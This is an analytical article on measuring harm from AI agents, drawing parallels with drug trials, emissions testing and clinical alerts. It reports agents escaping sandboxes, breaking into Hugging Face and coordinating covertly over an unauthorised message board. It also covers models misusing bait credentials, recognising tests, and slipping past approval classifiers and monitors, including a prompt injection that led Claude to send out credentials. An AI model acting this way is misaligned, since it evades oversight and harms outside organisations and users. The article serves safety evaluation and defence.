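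Delays like these undermine the evidence on a version even if someone eventually finds every harm. If a version is in service for 30 days and a leak takes 54 days to find, the developer will have replaced the version before its record shows a problem. Epidemiologists face a milder form of this problem when recent cases haven't all been reported, and they adjust the latest counts using past reporting delays. An agent developer could do the same, but only for the kinds of harm it eventually discovers.

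### Why a leak isn't just a milder injury

Informational harm can be serious even without physical injury, because some of it is permanent. Nobody can make a stranger forget a medical history they have read. Other informational harm is easy to reverse, at least in part. Railway restored PocketOS's deleted database, and a user can replace a stolen password in minutes, though the new password doesn't undo whatever the thief did with the old one.

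Altered records fall in between, because slow detection can turn a reversible harm into an irreversible one. Suppose an agent changes the bank details of a few suppliers, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. If someone notices within a week, the company can restore the correct details. If it takes 54 days, as in the Medicare case, every remaining backup contains the wrong ones.

The number of people affected also varies far more than it does on the roads. A fatal crash in the US kills about 1.1 people on average. Cyprus Mail's list of earlier Australian data breaches includes one at the health insurer Medibank that exposed the data of about 9.7 million people and one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the data of about 12.9 million. None of the listed breaches was attributed to AI agents.

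A count of incidents can be almost useless when their sizes differ greatly. If 99 leaks each expose ten people and one exposes a million, a safeguard that prevents the 99 small leaks would cut the number of incidents by 99% but the number of people exposed by only about 0.1%. A company might also go years without a large leak, so its average so far would be a poor guide to what to expect.

There is also no agreed scale for adding such harms together. Trauma researchers grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), and drug regulators call a reaction serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital. Agent developers mostly set their own grades. In one incident in Mediafax's report, agents that couldn't open each other's files uploaded a spreadsheet to a public file-sharing service. OpenAI gives that kind of incident the highest priority in its expanded monitoring, but no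 common standard requires other companies to do the same.

The line between informational and physical harm is also not always clear. An agent that changes the allergy entry in a patient's record edits only text, but the next prescription could then kill the patient. Other agents control machines directly. Anthropic has given some research laboratories and manufacturers access to a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification for agents that operate physical devices. The usual methods of machine safety and injury counting apply much more directly to a robot arm under an agent's control, though the arm's operator would still have to watch for information leaks.

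### What companies have to report

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, including those in which someone dies or an airbag deploys. Companies must report these crashes even if they don't think their software was to blame. The reports don't include every company's mileage, so they don't give a crash rate on their own, but they make it hard for a company to keep a serious crash secret.

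California's law on frontier AI, in force since January, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. The definition is narrow, as an analysis by the California State Assembly shows. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over the model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The final category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

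These rules didn't oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They presumably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach either, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. When developers do have to report, they report to the state, not the public. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which makes hacked companies disclose that they have lost data. But that duty falls on the victim, who may not know about the breach, and it wouldn't cover program files without personal information.

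Europe's rules are broader on paper. The EU's AI Act counts some violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, which could include leaks of personal data, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. EU data-protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator. As in California, the clock starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. This gives companies a reason not to audit themselves thoroughly, because any breach they find brings work and bad publicity.

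High reporting thresholds make sense because a regulator with a small staff could miss an important report among many trivial ones. The FDA receives roughly two million adverse-event reports a year. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that work on such rules isn't finished. For agents, a better trigger than proven injury would be an event that software can detect, such as an agent using a credential it wasn't given for the task or sending private data to an unapproved recipient. Like an airbag deployment, such an event could be reported before anyone worked out who was hurt.

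OpenAI now has its own voluntary process for disclosing incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes the process: any employee can flag an incident, and the company publishes it within six business days, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer, especially those involving third parties, so the public may wait longest for incidents like the Medicare breach. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI acknowledges neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that doesn't look like a security incident.

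Public databases can't fill the gap, because they mostly learn of incidents from companies and the press. Their dates can also mislead. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 1 September, but the breaches took place between April and July. A chart built from such dates would show when the news came out. OpenAI warned that the six incidents it published don't measure how often its models misbehave.

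### Estimating how much goes unseen

Agents have one large advantage over drugs and cars here. A developer can record all the text an agent reads, every command it issues and every reply it gets, then search the record years later for a problem nobody had thought of at the time. Hospitals have no comparable record of a patient who takes a pill at home. A bare list of API calls isn't enough, for the reason Anthropic gives, so the log also has to include which credential the agent used, what data it sent and what it had read just before.

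Such logs are sensitive because they contain copies of the private data that the safeguards are supposed to protect. In a small example reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents requested a page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, and the university's public traffic statistics showed the agents' queries and one user's access key. Developers therefore need to restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set period, which should be longer than they usually take to discover a breach.

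Retrospective audits work, but they can be slow and expensive. OpenAI's own review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs over $500,000 a day. AI systems filter possible cases before people examine them. A notice doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether information was meant to be public. The tiny rate found by dividing 100 by the billions of runs under review would mean little, because many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system.

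The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) carries a Reuters report that six independent investigations had traced OpenAI's agents to more than ten previously undisclosed websites, which the agents used to exchange messages. This activity didn't amount to hacking. Its discovery by several investigations suggests estimating $d$ with capture–recapture, a method epidemiologists already use. If two searches are independent, the share of one search's findings that the other also found estimates the other's detection probability.

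Suppose a developer's audit finds 80 incidents and outside researchers find 20, of which five are also in the audit. The audit caught a quarter of the outsiders' cases, so it probably caught about a quarter of all cases, which would put the total around 320. If obvious incidents are easier for both groups to find, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of the total too low. This method also requires the developer to publish enough detail for someone to match incidents across the two lists.

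Planted marker data gives a more direct estimate. A developer can put fake customer records or credentials where an agent might leak them, and set an alarm that goes off if anyone uses them. Anthropic did something similar after employees discussed a working malicious prompt on the company's internal Slack. Some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive string to the conversation to detect whether any of them picked it up.

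To measure $d$, the developer would stage a known number of harmless leaks without warning the people and software meant to notice them. If they catch 24 out of 60, the estimate of $d$ is 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.53. The company that needed 300,000 sessions would now need 750,000 with no recorded harm, or just over a million if it used the lower end of that interval. The staged leaks have to be as hard to spot as real ones, but a clever attacker's leak may be harder to spot than any the developer invents.

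Replaying an old incident is a weaker test. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a great improvement, since OpenAI originally learned of the breach a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI built the new system after studying that incident, so the result is closer to a static evaluation than to an estimate of $d$ for the next incident.

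Monitoring had more mixed results in a live incident on 20 September. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring took about 15 minutes to catch an agent using an outside chatbot, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then found similar cases that its monitoring had rated less seriously than it should have. In some, the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, and reviewers took this as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside service, although its requests had gone out. An agent can leak data even when it fails at its task, so the outgoing request is the event to count.

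A low number of reported incidents is therefore not reassuring unless the developer also publishes an estimate of $d$ for that kind of harm. Crash-style reporting is worth adopting if the law counts unauthorised access and disclosure as well as injury, and if it requires developers to keep detailed logs and have someone search them. Staged leaks can then show how much the search is likely to miss. When a disclosure can't be undone, even a perfect audit comes too late for the people whose information was exposed, so the developer has to prevent the agent from sending it.

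## Tests that the agent recognises or breaks out of

Even if a developer tests the right version in realistic conditions and records every harm, the measured rate of harm can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it is in a test. A drug can't do this, because its chemistry is the same in a trial as in ordinary use. The patients who take it and the doctors who judge its effects can respond to being in a trial, so researchers have developed ways to work around those responses.

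### What blinding can hide

Patients in a drug trial generally know they are in one, because researchers need their consent, but researchers can hide which treatment each patient gets. In a double-blind trial, one group takes the drug, the other takes an identical-looking placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who got which. Being in a trial may still lead patients to take their tablets more regularly or report feeling better, but this should happen in both groups, so most of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them.

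Blinding often fails. In an antidepressant trial that Rabkin and colleagues described in 1986, 78% of patients and 87% of doctors correctly guessed whether the patient was taking a drug or a placebo, probably helped by side effects and by whether the patient improved. Such guesses can bias results. In 2012, Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes, and found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

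Developers can't blind an agent the way medical trials blind patients, because they would have to hide the test itself, and the agent reads everything in the test. If a developer runs the same agent in the same sandbox with and without a filter, any suspicion of a test probably affects both sets of runs and partly cancels out, so the difference between their harm rates may be about right. The harm rate in either set could still be far from the rate in actual use.

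Models were already good at recognising tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on the transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996, so the signs of a test must have been fairly obvious. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, which suggests they may mistake real use for a test.

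An agent can also look for clues about where it is running. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to find out what it could about how and why it was running in one of the institute's sandboxes. The institute had blocked all outside network access except a connection to language models. According to UK AISI, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. This shows what an agent can find out, but because the agent was told to look, it doesn't show how often agents would do so without being asked.

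### The cars that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests by writing software that recognised when a car was being tested. At the time, regulators measured emissions mainly by running cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Nobody steers during such a test, and manufacturers knew the schedule in advance, so the engineers could use signs like these to identify one. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

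Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that ran the pollution controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In 2013, a West Virginia University team working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the difference by fitting portable analysers to three diesel cars and driving them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers in a laboratory.

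Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator kept testing and found emissions were still too high. After regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models, the company admitted the deception in September 2015, about 16 months after the university's team published its results.

European officials had been working on a road test since 2011, and the scandal added political pressure to finish it. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a 90- to 120-minute drive in town, in the country and on a motorway, with a portable emissions analyser attached. Regulators also kept the laboratory test. At first they let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable analysers are less accurate, and later tightened the allowance.

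This remedy required an analyser small enough to travel with the car, a legal limit to compare the readings with, and cars that outsiders could obtain without the manufacturer's help. It also required the excess emissions to be frequent. The Jetta exceeded the limit on every route the team drove, so a few trips were enough to detect the problem. If it had exceeded the limit on one trip in 100,000, the team would almost certainly have missed it.

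Agents can meet some of these requirements. Outsiders can pay to use many agents, and a detailed log can replace the analyser for harms that someone knows how to recognise in it. But serious misbehaviour is likely to be rare, and there may be no equivalent of Volkswagen's code, which engineers wrote deliberately and investigators could eventually read. A model may learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, and nobody can reliably find this learned response by inspecting the model's weights.

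### Leaving a way out on purpose

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), published on 24 November, describes an Anthropic test that gives Claude routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the test has more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, from light separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has an easily found flaw because the test is meant to measure whether the model will leave, rather than whether it can.

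The tasks are ordinary system administration, though the model can't finish some of them without leaving the sandbox. The bait is a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. The prompts may call for a thorough search or describe the work as urgent, but they never give the model permission to leave. AI judges removed prompts that did, along with unrealistic ones. The weakened sandbox is inside a second one with no connection to the outside world, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

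Anthropic ran six models without the safeguards it adds to its products. The four newest looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Anthropic counts this separately from misuse, which means using the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case: the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, having concluded that its task permits this.

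Misuse occurred in 25.8% of scenarios with Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% with Mythos 5.1, but only 0.6% to 1.6% with the four newer models, or about 10 to 27 cases in a set of 1,700. The scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, so they are less informative than 1,700 unrelated ones would be.

Anthropic says the rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in practice. The scenarios are far more tempting than ordinary work, which would make the rates too high, but the models' suspicion that they are being tested might make the rates too low. The four newer models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test more often (43% to 67% of scenarios) than the two older ones (29% and 36%). Anthropic can't tell whether the suspicion causes the restraint or both come from training.

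The published figures do limit how much the recorded suspicion could explain. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model mentions a test, and let $m_s$ and $m_u$ be the misuse rates in runs with and without such a mention. The overall misuse rate is

$$m = s\,m_s + (1-s)\,m_u$$

Suppose suspicion prevented misuse completely, so that $m_s = 0$. With the highest figures for any of the newer models, 1.6% misuse and 67% suspicion, the misuse rate in runs without suspicion would be 4.8%. That is three times the overall rate, but still well below the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

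More suspicion can't explain the whole improvement either. On the same assumption, Mythos 5 misused the bait in at least 36% of the runs where it didn't mention a test. If it had been suspicious in 67% of runs, its overall rate would have fallen to about 12%, still far above 1.6%. The same calculation for Mythos 5.1 gives about 6%.

The calculation covers only suspicion that the model puts into words. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can. The two can differ, since a model may be able to spot a test without mentioning it. If the newer models often spotted tests in Siren without saying so, suspicion could explain more of the drop than the published figures suggest.

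Suspicion could also make behaviour worse. O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. That is plausible, because breaking into a company does no harm if the company isn't real. But Claude can wrongly believe that a company isn't real, as in the breaches Anthropic found in its audit, where Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. If O'Rahilly is right, the newer models might misuse things even less often in real use than in Siren. Nobody can correct the Siren rates for suspicion without knowing whether it improves behaviour more than it worsens it.

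Training is another possible cause of the improvement. O'Rahilly told Wired that extra training against crossing boundaries "could be a driving factor", but Infobae reports that Anthropic doesn't think this training is enough to explain the result for Mythos 5.2. If the training tasks resembled Siren, some of the improvement may not extend to other situations. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a new drug can't learn from its predecessor's trial. Anthropic now uses Siren results in its release decisions, which gives its developers a reason to improve the score.

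Siren is more useful for comparing safeguards. When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. With these additions, the newer models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter, so a written rule that works well with one model may work badly with another. Giving the models a tool to report flaws in the sandbox also lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

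With both of these measures and auto mode's check on commands, misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. Anthropic had tuned the check on the same scenarios, so it may do worse on new ones. Clubic reports that two models' completion rates on tasks that didn't require leaving the sandbox fell by about nine percentage points.

### When a test reaches real systems

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer changes it and runs the test again. As Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*, an agent can change its own approach during the test. It can make a new plan, try another tool or write a program to get past an obstacle. The developer usually tells it what to achieve but not how. If the intended route fails, a real service outside the sandbox may become useful, and an agent that keeps trying is more likely to find a way to reach it.

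In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

In late August, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early accounts, such as Willison's, described an attempt to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked.

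In this case, the agents' awareness of the test contributed to the harm, since they wouldn't have investigated the scoring if they hadn't known they were being scored. The attack also made the test's results less reliable. If 1,200 independent runs produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 400. But agents that share messages and files aren't independent, and 1,200 of them may provide little more evidence than a few separate runs.

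Weaknesses in the systems surrounding the agents also contributed to the problem. Lu cites a September brief by the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, which examines how these weaknesses combined with the agents' misaligned behaviour. A developer can work on both, and strengthening those systems would help even if nobody fully understood the behaviour.

### Harm to people who never joined the test

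Drug trials can also hurt people, but mostly the volunteers. In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered organ failure within hours of taking an experimental antibody called TGN1412, though all survived. The researchers had given them the drug only minutes apart, so the last man had his dose before the first became seriously ill. European guidelines now recommend leaving time between dosing the first volunteers in such trials.

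Road tests are a closer parallel because they take place among people who haven't volunteered. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. The company relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was looking away from the road.

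AI developers also switch off safeguards for some tests, often with good reason, to see what the model does without them. Harm can spread further in these tests than in car tests, because a test car can hit only what is near it, while an agent with an internet connection can reach organisations that don't know about the test. However, most agent tests can't cause physical harm, and developers can seal off a sandbox much more completely than a public road.

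Lu suggests relaxing safeguards only inside an inner sandbox and leaving an outer boundary in force, as Siren does. Lu also recommends hiding the monitoring from the agent by sending the findings to people through a channel the agent can't read or alter. This is perhaps the closest an agent test comes to blinding, though the agent may still recognise the test.

Lu proposes that when a test has to stop, the developer should cancel every program and scheduled task the agent has started and have a separate checker confirm that nothing is still running. The article reports no experiments with these proposals, and they can't take back information that has already left the outer boundary.

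Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation before restarting them, and that it now asks unreleased models to try to break out so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. Those attempts need their own secure outer boundary. No boundary is likely to stay secure without this testing and repair. Kaviani expects models to keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

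Developers could also copy the gap that drug trials leave between volunteers by running one agent and reading its log before starting hundreds. A single agent might have behaved well in OpenAI's test, so the first run wouldn't necessarily have given a warning, but an agent running alone couldn't have recruited 700 others.

### Realistic sandboxes and ordinary work

More realistic sandboxes are worth building. If a model suspects a test because every file has the same date, the developer can vary the dates. Developers can measure progress by asking people and other models to tell test transcripts from real ones, as Needham and colleagues did. But even if these judges do no better than chance, the next model might still recognise the test from something they missed.

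Containment also limits realism. A safe test can't include a real bank or an open internet connection, and an agent may notice what is missing. A low misuse rate in a sandbox is therefore falsely reassuring if a developer presents it as the rate in deployment. A high rate is more informative. The 25.8% rate for Mythos 5 is a good reason to keep credentials out of that model's reach, even though it doesn't show how often the model would misuse one in deployment.

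For agents, the equivalent of a road test is a record of what they do on customers' real tasks. An agent may suspect it is being tested there too, but this no longer biases the result, because the suspicion is part of ordinary use and the record includes its effects. But a developer would still need 300,000 harm-free sessions to show a harm rate of no more than one in 100,000, and more if some harms go unnoticed.

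With its customers' agreement, a developer could also plant a non-working credential as bait in ordinary workspaces and record every attempt to use it. If the agent had the chance to use it in 30,000 independent sessions and never tried, the developer could be 95% confident that the agent would take such bait in fewer than one session in 10,000. This wouldn't show how the agent would treat a more useful credential or one that looked like bait.

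For harm that can't be undone, the developer should count the agent's attempts rather than its completed actions, and should use a control that the agent can't change to block each attempt before it takes effect.

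## Human approval as the last check

Many agents need a user's approval before they take actions such as running a command or sending a message. The software displays a request and waits for someone to click "allow" or "deny". Hospitals and car companies have long relied on people in much the same way. Their experience applies to agents better than most of their test methods do, but mainly as a warning about relying on human checks.

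### Alerts that clinicians override

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, because many alerts are unhelpful. The usual explanation for high rates is alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings after dozens that don't matter. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and found that prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers checked a sample of the overrides and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones,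 a difference that the override rates didn't reveal.

Hospitals can make an alert harder to dismiss, but this can delay treatment. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients.

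### Supervising a car that drives itself

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published a test-track study in which 76 people supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many had come to expect the car to deal with the problem. Similarly, a click on "allow" is poor evidence that a user has judged an AI agent's request.

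Two years later, Victor co-authored *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which had a much more favourable result. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. The cars touched another vehicle or person 17 times. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators hadn't taken over when they did, and predicted 29 more contacts. The operators therefore seem to have prevented 29 out of 46, or 63%. Some of the prevented contacts would have been very minor, and the predictions depend on Waymo's models of how other road users would have reacted.

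More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have changed whether there was a contact. This means the operators took over at least 29,000 times, or about once every 210 miles, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. A needless takeover had almost no downside for them. They also had no other work to do, already knew how to drive, and could watch a danger develop through the windscreen. Supervision can fail even in these conditions, as it did with Uber's operator in Tempe. An agent's user has few of these advantages and is usually trying to get something else done.

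### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests, and its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

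Both may be right, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because most requests are probably for routine commands that the user ought to approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the user approves 930. A careful user could have refused all 10 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. A careless user could have refused 70 harmless requests and approved everything harmful. If $q$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the user refuses, the approval rate is

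$$A = 1 - q\,r - (1-q)\,f$$

With $q = 0.01$, raising $r$ from 0 to 1 lowers $A$ by only one percentage point. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on $f$, while the user's value as a safeguard depends on $r$.

Measuring $r$ requires knowing which requests are harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's task. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 requests were overreaching, they would approve about 936, almost the same share as in Anthropic's older figure.

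Anthropic's own experiment found a much lower $r$. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An approval rate of around 93% could therefore mean that users let through four in ten harmful requests, or nearly nine in ten. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap. Yan described every action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. People often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for an object missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

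Neither experiment had real consequences. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Some of Yan's overreaching actions were quite benign. When participants saw every request, they approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

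### Fewer requests and different supervision

Fewer requests should mean less fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing, which lets an agent work freely inside set boundaries, cut requests by 84% in internal use. In the example, 160 of the 1,000 requests would remain. If these included all 10 harmful ones, the harmful share would rise from 1% to about 6%, which might make users more vigilant. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing fatigue would probably not be enough.

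Experienced users often stop approving individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising more like Waymo's operators, who stepped in only when they saw a reason to. But people interrupt an agent for many reasons, including a change of mind, so these figures don't show how much harm the interruptions prevent.

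### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic built auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, so its classifier decides whether to approve actions in the user's place, as well as protecting against prompt injections. The classifier doesn't check file reads, or file edits within the project. For other actions, a quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reconsiders only the flagged actions.

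Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tests behind the published error rates. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

The 17% miss rate is the least certain of these figures because it corresponds to only about nine of 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Adding the slower check means auto mode blocks far fewer harmless calls but misses more overeager actions. With the quick check alone, it would miss 6.6% of overeager actions and block 8.5% of harmless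 calls.

Applying these rates to the 1,000 requests gives only a rough comparison, because the rows come from different kinds of request. The table just illustrates how much an approval rate can hide.

| Who decides | Harmful requests allowed, out of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful user with a 93% approval rate | 0 | 60 |
| Careless user with a 93% approval rate | 10 | 70 |
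| Yan's participants, approving each action | 4 | 58 |
| Auto mode | 1.7 | 4 |

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

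Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that testers mostly approved. Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre AI check, such as a classifier, adds a lot of protection if it makes different mistakes from the person it assists.

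Anthropic's figures show that the testers and auto mode missed the same dangerous commands more often than chance would predict. Auto mode missed 116. The testers would have refused about 16 of those if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, but they refused only six. Adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%, so a tired user is a weak second layer of protection.

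### Why agents' requests are harder to judge

A driver can see that a car isn't slowing down and brake before it hits anything. Many of an agent's actions finish before anyone could react (the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds), so the user has to recognise the danger from the approval request alone. Three vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Anthropic by January 2026 could cause Claude Code to run an attacker's code before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

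Understanding an agent's approval request may take expertise that the user lacks, whereas a clinician or driver would already have the expertise their own task requires. Anthropic assumes that most Claude Code users can read commands but doesn't expect the same of office workers using Cowork. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. Even a developer can't tell what a script will do from a command such as "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). That paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the requests were uninformative (some reports had both problems).

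The consequences of an action may also appear in a service the user isn't looking at. A drug alert shows the patient's drug and the risk, but a request to delete a storage volume might show only an identifier. If PocketOS's agent had asked for approval first, the user would still have had to know which customers depended on that volume.

An attacker can influence the user's judgement as well as the agent's. An agent that has read planted instructions may describe a harmful command as a routine fix. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the input to auto mode's classifier so that they can't influence its decisions. Users don't normally have that protection. The attacker may even get the user to supply the instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt that included a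 request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Auto mode's clean scores on fixed sets of prompt injections don't cover this case, because the instruction appears to come from the user.

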